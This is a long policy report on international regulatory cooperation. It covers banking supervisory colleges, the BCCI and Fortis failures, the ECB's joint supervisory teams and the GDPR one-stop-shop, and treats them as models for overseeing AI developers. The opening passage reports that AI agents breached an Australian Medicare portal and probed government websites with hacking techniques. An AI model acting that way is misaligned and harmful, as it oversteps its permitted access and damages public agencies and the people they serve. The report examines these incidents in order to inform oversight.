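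Which incidents companies must report would depend on how the law defines a breach. Policy experts told the newspaper that the government might put the duty into privacy law, but a duty limited to personal information would not have covered the Medicare portal breach, in which, according to OpenAI, no personal information was taken. OpenAI's unpublished thresholds raise the same difficulty, since the company used them to decide that it could wait to notify the Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI is also setting up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The company under scrutiny chose the members, as it did for the outside review of the Hugging Face attack.

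### Records and help from abroad

In the email of 10 September, OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia's security staff and to provide "supporting evidence". What that evidence was, and how much of it Australia received, is not public. The company later offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs when The Record examined the case. Investigators from the Signals Directorate could examine the portal's server, which should show commands run and files written. Information about the agent's task, its reasoning and the places it had tried before all came from OpenAI.

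It is unclear whether Australia asked American authorities for help. When Albanese announced the taskforce, he listed only Australian bodies, and he described a direct conversation with Altman but no contact with the FBI or the Federal Trade Commission. Australia may still have made a request, since governments often keep them confidential. It probably could not yet use mutual legal assistance, because in September it was still asking its lawyers whether there was a crime to investigate.

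American or Canadian investigators would want many of the same logs as the Australian taskforce if they looked into hacking attempts by AI agents on sites in their own countries. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, linked OpenAI to swarms of agents that had used common hacking techniques to probe Australia's Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. OpenAI told The Record that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Transluce also found that AI agents had made crude hacking attempts on the websites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, where officials reported no sign of compromise.

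## Supervisory colleges in banking

The authorities that questioned OpenAI in 2026 started after the harm was done and mostly worked alone. Banking supervisors instead have a standing arrangement called a supervisory college, in which regulators from several countries oversee the same international bank and keep in regular contact, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The home authority usually chairs the college, and the host authorities supervise the bank's foreign branches, which are legally part of the parent bank, and its foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies that the parent owns. Supervisors developed colleges in response to a series of bank failures. One of the failed banks, the site of the largest fraud in banking history, already had a college.

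### Herstatt and the Concordat

On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. The business day had ended in Germany but not in New York, so banks that had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche marks did not receive the dollars it owed them. The closure of a fairly small German bank thus caused losses and alarm in several countries. Later that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries set up what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

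In 1975 the committee issued a report on supervising banks' foreign establishments, which became known as the Concordat. It divided the work between home and host authorities, with the aim that no foreign bank office should escape supervision. A 1983 revision added that the home authority should look at the whole group together, which supervisors call consolidated supervision. The committee could not enforce these texts, which are binding only in countries that put them into their own law. The scheme also assumed that every international bank had a home authority able and willing to examine the whole group, but the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had no such authority.

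### BCCI

BCCI opened its first London branch in 1972 and spread to more than 60 countries. Its two main banking companies were incorporated in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but it did little business in either place. The Luxembourg company had 47 branches in 13 countries and the Cayman company had 63 in 28. Other companies in the group ran another 255 offices, according to the Treasury minister who opened a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1992).

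*The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 report on the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) by the American senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes why each country left supervision of the group to others. Luxembourg did not supervise the group as a whole because BCCI did no real banking there. The Cayman Islands did not regulate the banks they licensed. BCCI's managers ran most of the business from London, but the Bank of England, then Britain's banking supervisor, regarded it as a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of the other two. BCCI also split its audit between two firms, so no auditor saw the whole group either.

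Supervisors had doubts about BCCI early on. In the mid-1970s New York's state banking regulator, John Heimann, blocked the purchase of a New York bank by a buyer backed by BCCI. Heimann had found that BCCI had no central regulator and no accounts for the whole group, so nobody could establish its true financial position. The Bank of England also had doubts, and in 1979 it let BCCI take deposits but refused it the status of a full bank.

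Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who led the official British inquiry, thought this was too lenient. His report said the Bank was obliged to refuse a licence if a group's structure kept the Bank from finding out how the business was done. When a member of Parliament read out that passage in the Commons debate, the minister replied that Bingham had also found no concrete evidence of malpractice in 1979. The minister had pointed out earlier in the debate that BCCI was profitable that year, Luxembourg was not complaining and the auditors had not qualified their reports. But the auditors and the Luxembourg supervisors each saw only part of the group, and the profit figures came from BCCI itself.

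The BCCI college first met in May 1988, with members from Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain, according to a written answer in Hansard (1991). The supervisors had wanted a better view of the whole group for some time, and this became easier after BCCI appointed Price Waterhouse as its single auditor in late 1987. Other authorities joined later, including Hong Kong's in July 1989. One of the college's main aims was to make BCCI simplify its structure.

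In early 1990 Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that BCCI had large hidden losses and that there was evidence of fraud. Kerry and Brown report that the Bank responded by trying to keep BCCI open. Under an agreement in April 1990, the government of Abu Dhabi, whose rulers were the main shareholders, would cover the losses and Price Waterhouse would certify the accounts. The Bank kept the problems secret from depositors and let BCCI move its headquarters, senior staff and records to Abu Dhabi. It later agreed provisionally to a plan to divide BCCI into three banks, in London, Abu Dhabi and Hong Kong, which would have brought back the old weakness. Then in June 1991 Price Waterhouse reported fraud on a scale it could not measure, and the Bank led the closure of BCCI on 5 July.

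The Bank of England called Kerry's conclusions "extraordinary" and said they had "no factual basis", according to the International Compliance Association's *The BCCI Scandal*. Bingham found mistakes but no cover-up, according to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's summary, which a minister repeated in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1992). The Kerry and Bingham reports differ more about the Bank's motives than about the events, and in both accounts BCCI's college failed to stop the fraud.

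The main weakness of the BCCI college was that none of its members was responsible for the whole bank. Bingham concluded that the Bank of England had relied for too long on the Luxembourg authorities to take the lead, when Luxembourg had little to do with the business. A college lets supervisors combine what they know, but the people who knew most about BCCI were outside it. According to the Chancellor's summary, the majority shareholders had not told the Bank of England everything they knew, Price Waterhouse had not described the fraud plainly enough as it emerged, and the Bank of England had not followed up the leads it did receive. The college could press BCCI to change its structure, but it had no powers of its own, and only a national authority could withdraw a licence.

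The minister gave the college some credit, saying that the full extent of the fraud started to emerge only when Price Waterhouse took over the whole audit and the supervisors began to meet. The auditor probably deserves most of that credit, since the evidence of 1990 and 1991 came from its reports. Terence Higgins, a Conservative member of Parliament, argued in the same debate that there should have been a single lead regulator from the start, and that losses would have been far smaller if the authorities had refused to make a special arrangement for BCCI. Bingham wrote that one could only speculate about how events would have gone if the Bank had done better. Higgins's argument still seems right to me in one respect, without any speculation, because BCCI had been trading for 16 years by 1988 and a college could not replace the home authority that BCCI lacked.

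Later rules addressed this gap. In 1992 the Basel Committee adopted minimum standards requiring every bank that branches abroad to have a home supervisor able to supervise the whole group. The British government promised a law to let the Bank of England refuse or withdraw a licence when a complex structure or a secretive jurisdiction obstructed supervision. The US Congress had already brought foreign banks' state-licensed branches, which had largely escaped federal scrutiny, under the Federal Reserve.

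### Fortis and the G20

Unlike BCCI, the Belgian and Dutch banking and insurance group Fortis had a home authority, Belgium, and Belgian and Dutch supervisors who had worked together on the group for years. When Fortis ran out of funding in late September 2008, the governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put €11.2 billion into it. The joint rescue lasted less than a week. On 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and Belgium then took over the Belgian bank and agreed to sell most of it to BNP Paribas of France.

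Supervisors had cooperated on banks that were still operating, but the economist Thorsten Beck (2025) writes that their memoranda and colleges did not extend to managing bank failures. He repeats a remark by Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, that banks are "global during life and national in death". When a bank was failing, the money to deal with it came from national budgets.

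The G20 governments responded at their Washington summit in November 2008 by calling for a college for every major cross-border financial institution. In London in April 2009, they set a June deadline for the remaining ones. The Basel Committee published good practice principles for colleges in 2010 and revised them in 2014. Supervisors and other authorities also formed separate crisis management groups for the largest banks, to plan what to do if one failed.

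### How a college works

The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) sets out the global model. In this model, members of a college share information and coordinate their work, but the college generally does not make decisions, and each authority keeps its own legal duties.

The home authority first decides which host authorities join the college. It looks at how much of the group's risk sits in each host country and whether the bank runs a regional hub there. It should also consider how much the bank matters to the host country, which can be very different from how much the country matters to the bank. In 2017 the Italian bank UniCredit held 24% of the market in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Beck notes, but its subsidiary there made up 0.4% of the group's balance sheet. Bosnia's supervisors had good reason to want a close relationship with UniCredit's home authority,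 which had little reason to spend time on them. If the home authority leaves out a host authority that then asks why, it should explain.

Supervisors tend to share less in a large group, so many banks have a core college, which may consist of only two supervisors, and a wider "universal" college. The core members see detailed material, such as capital and liquidity plans, while the wider group gets general information about the bank's risks and how each authority supervises it. The home authority can also invite insurance or securities regulators when the bank does a lot of business in their field.

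Members need confidentiality agreements before they exchange much information. These are usually memoranda of understanding between pairs of authorities, but where two members have none, the college can adopt an agreement of its own. These agreements cannot override national secrecy laws, so the committee asks each authority to tell the others in advance what its law forbids it to share.

The home authority then runs the college. It sends out agendas and papers, keeps the contact list, records what each member has agreed to do and often maintains a secure website. The core colleges of the largest banks should meet in person at least once a year, with calls and messages in between. At least one home authority sends its hosts a quarterly newsletter about the bank.

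Most of the joint work goes into a shared risk assessment. The home authority sets a deadline for each host authority to report on the part of the bank in its country, then uses the reports to assess the group. Hosts use the home authority's assessment of functions that the bank runs centrally. Members may discuss stress tests, which estimate the bank's losses in a bad year, and divide up the review of the bank's internal risk models. Some have inspected a bank's models together on site. The home authority also combines the members' requests for documents so that the bank doesn't have to answer the same question several times. A host that cannot get information from the bank's local managers can ask the home authority for it.

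Finally, the college prepares for a crisis. For a bank with no crisis management group, the members write a plan for what each authority would do. For a bank that has one, the college keeps the contact lists and other basic information current, and the home authority briefs hosts outside the group. The committee concedes that it is not always clear when a troubled bank should pass from the college to the crisis group, and that the law may stop a home authority from sharing information in a crisis.

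### Joint decisions in the European Union

Colleges for banks in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) follow the same pattern, but the law requires the supervisors to cooperate and to make some decisions jointly. The most important is how much capital the group and each of its subsidiaries must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. A higher requirement makes a bank safer but usually less profitable, so home and host authorities have reasons to disagree.

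The home authority, which EU law calls the consolidating supervisor, sends the others a report with its risk assessment of the group. The authorities then have four months to reach a joint decision. If they cannot agree, the home authority sets the requirement for the group and each host sets the one for the subsidiary in its own country. Before the four months end, any of them can instead refer the dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors. The others must then wait for its ruling, which is due within a month and binds them.

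If talks fail, a host authority that is worried about its local subsidiary can set the requirement itself. National authorities in the European system therefore give up less power than the term "joint decision" suggests, and the home authority has a reason to persuade the hosts. Supervisors from outside the area can take part if the members agree that their confidentiality rules are equivalent. They can contribute to the risk assessment and the decisions, but the outcome does not bind them.

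### Evidence on whether colleges work

Bank failures are too rare to compare failure rates with and without a college, so researchers use measures of risk. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2022), in *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision*, collected the supervisory agreements among 93 countries (4,278 possible pairs) from 1995 to 2013. They distinguished four forms of cooperation: a memorandum on sharing information, a college, a memorandum on crisis management, and a common supervisor. By 2013, 522 pairs, or about 12%, had some agreement. The form is known for 441 of these pairs, and a college was the closest form of cooperation for 220 of them.

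For each of 197 international banks, they then worked out how much of its foreign business was in countries whose supervisors had an agreement with its home authority. This gives an index from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.6. They compared the index with the bank's Z-score:

Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of return on assets

The Z-score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. The method compares each bank with its own average over the years, so that a bank that was always cautious doesn't make cooperation look effective. It also removes changes that affected all banks in a given year.

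A rise of one standard deviation in the index (0.445) went with a Z-score about 24% higher. A rise of that size is roughly equivalent to agreements going from covering 40% of a bank's foreign business to covering 85%. When Beck and colleagues split the sample by size, the same rise went with a Z-score 53% higher among the smaller half, and they found no significant effect among the larger banks. (They read these percentages directly from a logarithmic scale; the exact conversions are about 27% and 70%.) The smaller banks' profits became steadier, while their capital and profitability did not change significantly, which suggests that cooperation led them to take fewer risks. The association was also stronger where supervisors were stricter and where outside auditors had to check the accounts.

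Cooperation might follow from stability instead of causing it, or supervisors might be quicker to sign agreements about banks that worry them. To account for this, the study used how similarly countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly to predict which would cooperate, since a single bank's health can hardly affect a country's votes. The result held but fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. But countries that vote alike may also trade more or have similar economies, which could affect their banks directly. Beck and colleagues write that they cannot provide conclusive evidence of causation.

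The study offers encouraging evidence about cooperation in general but less about colleges. Its main index treats every form of agreement alike, so it cannot show whether a college does more than a memorandum. It also found no effect at large banks, which is awkward because the G20 wanted colleges for those banks. Beck and colleagues suggest that large banks may be too complex to supervise well even with cooperation.

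*Cooperation Externalities*, by the same three economists, found that banking groups shift lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries that the agreements do not cover. Beck adds that this happens less in countries with strict supervision of their own, and that local firms can gain from the extra lending. A college that leaves out some host countries may therefore make the bank riskier in those countries.

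The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) found that information-sharing, joint risk assessment and crisis preparation had improved since 2015. It also found that colleges still faced legal limits on sharing information, shortages of staff and money, and differing expectations between home and host authorities.

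The newest findings come from the EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026), which covers six colleges that the agency followed closely in 2025. Its staff attended nine meetings, five of them entirely online, and judged cooperation good overall. Most of the colleges invited the bank to present and answer questions. The weaknesses mostly concerned the balance between home and host authorities. The home authority sometimes supplied most of the information and did most of the work of challenging other members' views. Papers sometimes arrived shortly before the meeting, and members tended to discuss the bank one subsidiary at a time rather than look at risks across the group. Some colleges settled parts of their capital decisions mainly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed numbers.

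Six colleges are a small sample, and the EBA chose them partly because it expected some to have room for improvement. It also takes part in colleges and signs their cooperation agreements, so it is partly reviewing its own work. Still, it has been willing to report failure. EBA (2025), its last review of the separate colleges that deal with money laundering, found that they exchanged information effectively but had yet to achieve a key aim, dealing jointly with problems that affect several parts of a group. A&O Shearman's *EBA fifth and final report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges* adds that supervisors did not always give the most resources to the most important colleges. Colleges seem to share information well but find it hard to act on it together.

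### Whether home authorities hide bad news

Critics can point out that a home authority has most reason to keep quiet when its bank is in trouble. If the trouble becomes known, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and host authorities may lock up the bank's assets in their own countries to protect local customers. Either could bring down a bank that the home authority still hopes to save.

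In the BCCI case, a supervisor with close knowledge of a failing bank put the rescue before a foreign colleague's direct request. According to Kerry and Brown, the Federal Reserve asked the Bank of England in the spring of 1990 about BCCI's loans against shares in First American, a Washington bank that BCCI secretly controlled. The Bank of England withheld important information to protect its rescue plan and avoid a run, which delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The episode does not show a college member deceiving its own college, because the Bank of England was not formally BCCI's home authority and the United States was not among the college's four founding members.

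There is wider evidence that supervisors put their own country first. Beck describes a study with Radomir Todorov and Wolf Wagner of how late supervisors stepped in at failing banks during the financial crisis. They measured lateness by the price of insurance against the bank's default when supervisors intervened, since a higher price means the bank was already in worse condition. Supervisors stepped in later when more of the bank's deposits and assets were abroad, and earlier when foreigners held more of its shares. The explanation is that shareholders gain if a weak bank is allowed to gamble on recovery, while depositors and borrowers lose if it fails. When those depositors are foreign, the home country bears less of the losses from waiting.

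Defenders of colleges can reply that supervisors share most of the useful information long before a crisis. In the colleges that the EBA followed, members discussed early warnings such as worsening loans and falling capital ratios. A host authority that has followed a bank for years is also harder to mislead, and the same supervisors meet in other colleges, where a reputation for concealment would hurt them. Beck and colleagues found that the link between cooperation and stability at smaller banks was no weaker during the financial crisis. This is evidence against the idea that cooperation is worthless under stress, although the study measured the banks' risk and cannot show how candid their supervisors were.

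Host supervisors can also protect themselves in ways that do not depend on candour. They can inspect the local subsidiary, question its managers and require it to keep its own capital and cash, and in the EU they can refuse a joint decision. But Beck points out that when small countries fence off their subsidiaries in this way, they lose some of the benefits of cross-border banking.

The objection is therefore strongest in the last weeks before a bank fails, when the home authority's interests differ most from those of the hosts, and much weaker during the years of ordinary supervision before that. Confidentiality agreements and regular meetings do not change who pays when a bank fails. Euro-area governments went further in 2014 and moved supervision of their largest banks to the European Central Bank, so much of the information that national authorities used to exchange about those banks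 now stays within one institution.

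## The European Central Bank's joint supervisory teams

A joint supervisory team is a group of officials from the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities who supervise one large bank together. Every bank that the ECB supervises directly has one. The authorities in a supervisory college exchange information but make most decisions separately, while a joint team works for a single supervisor, which can demand documents, inspect offices and set capital requirements in 21 countries.

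### Why euro-area governments went further than colleges

Before 2014 each euro-area country supervised its own banks. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in an interview in the ECB's annual report for 2023 that supervisors had often ignored cross-border risks and applied different standards.

After 2008 this arrangement became very expensive. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) describes the resulting spiral. Governments borrowed to rescue their banks, the extra debt made the governments look less safe, and this raised the banks' borrowing costs. Ireland needed an international rescue in 2010 after taking on its banks' losses, and in June 2012 Spain asked its euro-area partners for up to €100 billion for its banks.

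Colleges could not stop this, because they left each country to pay for rescuing its own banks. Germany and other creditor countries were unwilling to share the cost of rescuing banks that others supervised. On 29 June 2012 euro-area leaders agreed that their joint rescue fund could put money directly into banks once a single supervisor was operating. The supervisor started work within two and a half years, but the fund has never used that power.

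The ECB has supervised banks since November 2014 under Regulation 1024/2013, which EU governments adopted unanimously in October 2013. The ECB and the national authorities together make up the Single Supervisory Mechanism. Countries outside the euro can join through an arrangement called close cooperation, as Bulgaria did in 2020. Under this arrangement, the ECB had to send instructions to the Bulgarian National Bank, which issued the decisions. Since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, the ECB has addressed Bulgarian banks directly, according to its annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026).

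The ECB directly supervises banks that count as "significant". A bank usually qualifies if its assets exceed €30 billion, if they exceed both €5 billion and 20% of its country's economic output, or if it is one of the country's three most significant banks. The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) counts 112 such groups from 1 January 2026, containing 820 separate companies. National authorities supervise the other 1,828 banks under ECB guidelines. These banks hold about 15% of the assets, and more than three-quarters of them are in Germany and Austria. The ECB can take over supervision of any of them, and it used this power to keep the Lithuanian bank Artea under direct supervision when it no longer qualified as one of its country's top three.

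### Inside a team

If a French bank has a large subsidiary in Italy, the ECB appoints the coordinator of the bank's joint supervisory team, who generally does not come from the bank's home country and serves for three to five years, according to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*. The French and Italian authorities each supply a sub-coordinator, who looks after a subject such as credit risk or one part of the group, and experts who do much of the daily work. In a large team, the coordinator and sub-coordinators divide up the tasks. The bank reports its data once, and the regulation is meant to give the ECB and the national authorities the same information.

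A foreign coordinator has less reason than a French one to protect a French bank, and rotation keeps anyone from growing too close to its managers. In 2016 the auditors found that, contrary to the ECB's own guidance, 18 of 123 coordinators came from the country where their bank had its head office. The ECB planned to move them by about mid-2017.

The auditors found that teams averaged about 44 full-time posts for the largest and most complex banks and about five for the smallest. In most of the biggest teams, at least 70% of the staff came from the bank's own country. A team would struggle without these officials, who speak the language and know the local law. But their large share also means that the person in charge is often a newcomer who depends on people who supervised the bank before the ECB did.

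Each year the team plans its work on the bank and carries out the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process. It scores the bank's business model, management, and risks to capital and liquidity (the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time). Scores run from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), and the average in 2025 was 2.5. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold on top of the legal minimum.

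Teams rely mainly on documents and meetings, and separate groups of inspectors check what banks tell the teams. Before an inspection, the team's coordinator and the head of the inspection agree in writing on its scope. The inspectors then work mostly on the bank's premises and let the bank comment on a preliminary report. The authority that the head of the inspection works for and a central division at the ECB check the draft for consistency. Finally, the team decides what the bank must do about the inspectors' findings, and the coordinator writes to the bank with recommendations.

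The ECB can inspect without notice if necessary. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the order is authentic and that any use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is needed. A regulator with this power over AI developers could collect agent records in every participating country without help from foreign regulators.

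The ECB launched 163 inspections in 2025, along with 77 investigations of the models that banks use to calculate their own capital needs. Together they produced almost 63% of its new supervisory measures. The ECB may choose inspection heads from any participating authority, and a head from another country should be harder for the home authority to influence. However, the auditors found that a home or host supervisor led most early inspections. National authorities had little reason to send staff abroad, since the ECB agreed in 2015 to pay travel costs but not salaries.

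### From the team to a binding decision

The French bank's yearly capital requirement would start as a proposal from its team. ECB staff outside the team compare the proposal with those for similar banks. The Supervisory Board then considers a draft decision, and the bank normally has two weeks to comment before the board finalizes it.

The board consists of a chair, a vice-chair, four ECB representatives and one voting representative from each of the 21 participating countries. It usually decides by simple majority, so France's representative has one vote out of 27. The board makes most decisions in writing. Members have at least five working days to respond, and any three voting members can object and force a discussion at the next meeting.

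The draft then goes to the Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's six-member Executive Board and the governors of the euro-area central banks. The draft is adopted automatically unless the Council objects within ten working days. This step exists because the EU treaties make the Governing Council the ECB's main decision-making body, and a regulation could not transfer that role to a new board. The ECB then sends the decision to the bank. Of the 113 groups it supervised in January 2025, 32 had asked for formal decisions in a language other than English.

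In a college, a French and an Italian supervisor who disagreed could each set the requirement for the part of the group in their own country. In the ECB's system, both vote on one decision that binds the whole group within the participating countries. The ECB still needs colleges for subsidiaries in other countries, such as Poland or Britain.

The system would probably stall if every decision went through the full procedure. The ECB made 2,549 supervisory decisions in 2025. Nearly half concerned whether a bank's managers or directors were suitable, and only 4% concerned the capital reviews. Heads of ECB units took 1,395 of the decisions under delegated powers, and the other 1,154 went through the Governing Council.

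### National law and the courts

EU banking law consists partly of regulations, which apply directly, and partly of directives, which each country writes into its own statutes. The ECB must apply those statutes, so it may apply French law to one bank and Portuguese law to another. If a power exists only in national law and belongs to the national authority, the ECB can instruct that authority to use it. About 7% of the 2025 decisions concerned national powers.

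A bank that objects to a decision can ask the ECB's Administrative Board of Review for an opinion. The board's members are independent of the ECB, but their opinions do not bind it. The board completed 44 opinions from 2014 to 2025. In 12 of them it recommended withdrawing the decision, amending it or improving its reasoning, and ten of those date from before 2020. The bank can also sue in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice.

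Two judgments settled who is in charge. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a development bank that belongs to a German state, had more than €30 billion in assets but argued that it was a low-risk bank that the German authorities could supervise well enough. The Court of Justice rejected this in May 2019. It held that the ECB's competence covers all banks, and that national authorities help to exercise it when they supervise the smaller ones. The ECB therefore does not have to prove, bank by bank, that it would do the job better. (The German bank escaped anyway, because new EU legislation exempted it by name that year.)

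The other case concerned Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, whose company Fininvest held a large stake in the Mediolanum banking group. After his conviction for tax fraud, the Bank of Italy proposed that the ECB oppose the holding, and the ECB did so in October 2016. Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the Bank of Italy's proposal in an Italian court. In December 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that where the ECB makes the final decision, only the EU courts can review the procedure, including the national authority's preparatory work. The ruling prevents an Italian court and an EU court from reaching opposite conclusions about the same case.

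However, the single route can be slow. The Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision in September 2024, almost eight years after the ECB made it and more than a year after Berlusconi died.

### What the auditors found

The ECB originally aimed to provide a quarter of the team staff and have national authorities provide the rest. The auditors found no explanation for this ratio. The ECB had budgeted for 403 posts, so the ratio implied 1,209 national ones. The national authorities offered 1,005 in 2013, a figure the ECB says included some people who did other work. By January 2015, 801 were in place.

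When the Supervisory Board discussed staffing that April, some members said they had never promised any staff and had only answered a survey. In September the board's chair wrote to 21 authorities and asked 12 of them for more people. Six agreed in full, five agreed in part, and one at first refused. The chair noted in the letters that the European system had about 60% of the American supervisors' capacity per bank.

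The ECB also had little say over who joined the teams. National authorities chose which of their staff to send, and the ECB had never rejected a candidate from any of the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire. Members took instructions from the coordinator, while their pay and promotion depended on managers at home. Of the authorities that replied, 80% received feedback from the ECB on their staff's performance, but only 33% used it in their own appraisals.

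The same weakness affected inspections. By October 2015 the teams had requested 576 inspections that year, and the ECB had approved 250, partly because of a lack of staff. Inspectors had carried out 235, of which the ECB's central inspection division led only 29, or 12%. The ECB supplied 8% of the inspectors. The auditors recommended that it greatly increase its presence and have more inspections led by people from outside the inspected bank's country.

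Seven years later, the ECB still provided only about 7% of on-site staff, according to ECB (2023), the bank's reply to a second audit. The ECB conceded that in 2021 it could not find staff within the system for 10% of one group of priority investigations and 26% of another. It planned to add 43 permanent posts in 2023 to replace outside consultants. Nine of the 22 national supervisors still supplied too few people to the teams, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023).

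In the second audit, *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023), the European Court of Auditors also questioned whether the ECB was tough enough. The auditors examined the ECB's 2021 review, including ten banks with many bad loans, and concluded that the ECB did not systematically use its powers when banks lacked sound ways to measure such loans. They also found that the ECB tended to set extra capital requirements for the riskiest banks at the bottom of the range its own method allowed.

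The ECB replied that capital should not always rise in step with risk, because other measures, such as ordering a bank to change how it manages its loans, may work better. It also pointed out that bad loans fell by 13% between the start of the system and early 2017, when it published its guidance on them, and by another 48% by the end of 2020. The decline was about 6% a year before the guidance and 16% a year after it. The faster decline supports the ECB's argument, but Italy and Greece also offered state guarantees that made bad loans easier to sell, and the figures cannot separate the two effects. They also provide little evidence about whether the ECB was too gentle with the worst banks. The ECB accepted most of the auditors' recommendations, accepted two in part and rejected one.

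The evidence on staffing is stronger because the ECB's own letters and replies confirm it. The auditors could not check everything in 2016 because the ECB withheld documents it considered outside their remit. The two institutions signed a memorandum of understanding in October 2019, according to an interview by Bufacchi (2023). A central supervisor evidently needs an outside body with a clear right to see its files, or nobody can tell whether the joint teams work.

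### ABLV and the limits of a regional supervisor

ABLV was one of Latvia's largest banks, with many customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries, and the ECB supervised it directly. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit accused the bank of building its business around money laundering and of handling payments linked to North Korea's weapons programme. The unit proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for ABLV. The proposal had no immediate legal effect, but a bank can hardly make payments in dollars without such accounts, and customers withdrew roughly €600 million within days.

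The ECB instructed the Latvian regulator to freeze ABLV's payments, and on 23 February, ten days after the American announcement, it concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing large banks, decided that a European rescue procedure was not in the public interest. ABLV then went into liquidation under Latvian law.

The joint team could assess ABLV's capital and cash, but checking it for money laundering was the Latvian regulator's job, because Regulation 1024/2013 left that task with national authorities. The ECB lacked the power to investigate the conduct that led to the bank's collapse. The EU has since created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial groups directly from 2028.

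A wider mandate would not have given the ECB control over access to dollars, which depends on American law. In 2025 the ECB also supervised 14 subsidiaries of non-EU banks, with €1.9 trillion in assets, but only as a host authority. A European regulator of AI agents, such as the AI Office, is in the same position with American developers. It can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but the US government could cut off access to the model, and the regulator's inspectors may be unable to reach the developer's engineers and original records.

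### What made the system possible

Euro-area governments could give the ECB specific tasks in supervising banks without a new treaty, because Article 127(6) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already allowed this by unanimous vote. Without that clause, every national parliament would have had to ratify an amendment, which could have taken years. The clause excludes insurance companies, which is why the ECB does not supervise them.

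Supervisors from different countries could also assess a bank against largely the same standards, because the EU adopted detailed capital rules in 2013. The auditors noted that national laws still differed, and the ECB has to keep updating a common policy on the choices that EU law leaves open to supervisors.

The ECB charges banks for its supervision. The fees for 2025 were €690 million, about 0.16% of the banks' administrative costs, and significant banks paid 95.5% of the total. The ECB's supervisors therefore do not depend on national budgets, but the national members of the teams are on their own authorities' payrolls, which may help explain why the shortages have lasted so long.

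Governments had known for decades that national supervisors struggled with international banks, but they gave up control only when the crisis endangered their public finances and Germany made it a condition of sharing the cost. The AI agent incidents of 2026 have not put any government under comparable pressure.

Buch has suggested that European banking supervision could be a model for other policy areas that need closer integration. As the system's chair, she has an interest in saying so, and few areas have all four of these advantages. But a mixed team with a coordinator from another country needs fewer of them than a central supervisor does. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, joint examination teams that include ECB experts now help oversee the technology companies that Europe's financial firms depend on most, and the authority leading the oversight reimburses the ECB for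 its experts' costs.

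## The GDPR one-stop-shop and its disputes

European privacy law divides power differently from both the banking colleges and the ECB. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, one national authority, called the lead authority, investigates a cross-border case on behalf of the others. The rule that a company answers mainly to its lead authority is known as the one-stop-shop. Authorities in other countries where the company's conduct affects people can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If the lead authority and the objecting authorities cannot settle the disagreement, all the national authorities vote, and the result binds the lead authority.

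The one-stop-shop covers the thirty countries of the European Economic Area. Meta, Google, TikTok and X have their European head offices in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is usually the lead authority in the biggest cases. The other authorities have repeatedly overruled it, mostly because they thought its fines too low or its inquiries too narrow.

### How a case moves between authorities

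Article 56 of the GDPR makes the authority of the country where a company has its main establishment the lead authority for its cross-border cases. The main establishment is normally the company's head office in the EU, or another EU office if the decisions about personal data are made there. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the heads of the national authorities sit, decided in February 2024 that a head office counts as the main establishment only if it makes those decisions. If a company makes all of them in California, it has no lead authority, however large its Dublin office, and any national authority can act against it on its own territory. The authority that receives a complaint with purely local effects can handle it, unless the lead authority decides within three weeks to take the case.

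The lead authority investigates, hears the company and sends the other authorities a draft decision. Most of the steps that follow have short time limits.

| Step | GDPR article | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority investigates and writes a draft | 60 | None in weeks or months, only "without delay" |
| Other authorities object to the draft | 60 | 4 weeks |
| Other authorities object to a revised draft | 60 | 2 weeks |
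| Board decides by a two-thirds majority | 65 | 1 month from a complete file, plus 1 month in complex cases |
| Board decides by simple majority if that fails | 65 | 2 more weeks |
| Lead authority issues its final decision | 65 | 1 month after the Board notifies it |
| An authority's own emergency measures | 66 | Last for at most 3 months |
| Board decides an urgent request | 66 | 2 weeks |

An objection must be "relevant and reasoned", which means it must dispute whether the company broke the law or whether the proposed penalty is lawful, and show that the draft would put people's rights at significant risk. The Board rules on these objections and tells the lead authority what to change. Only the lead authority writes to the company, and it issues the final decision in its own name.

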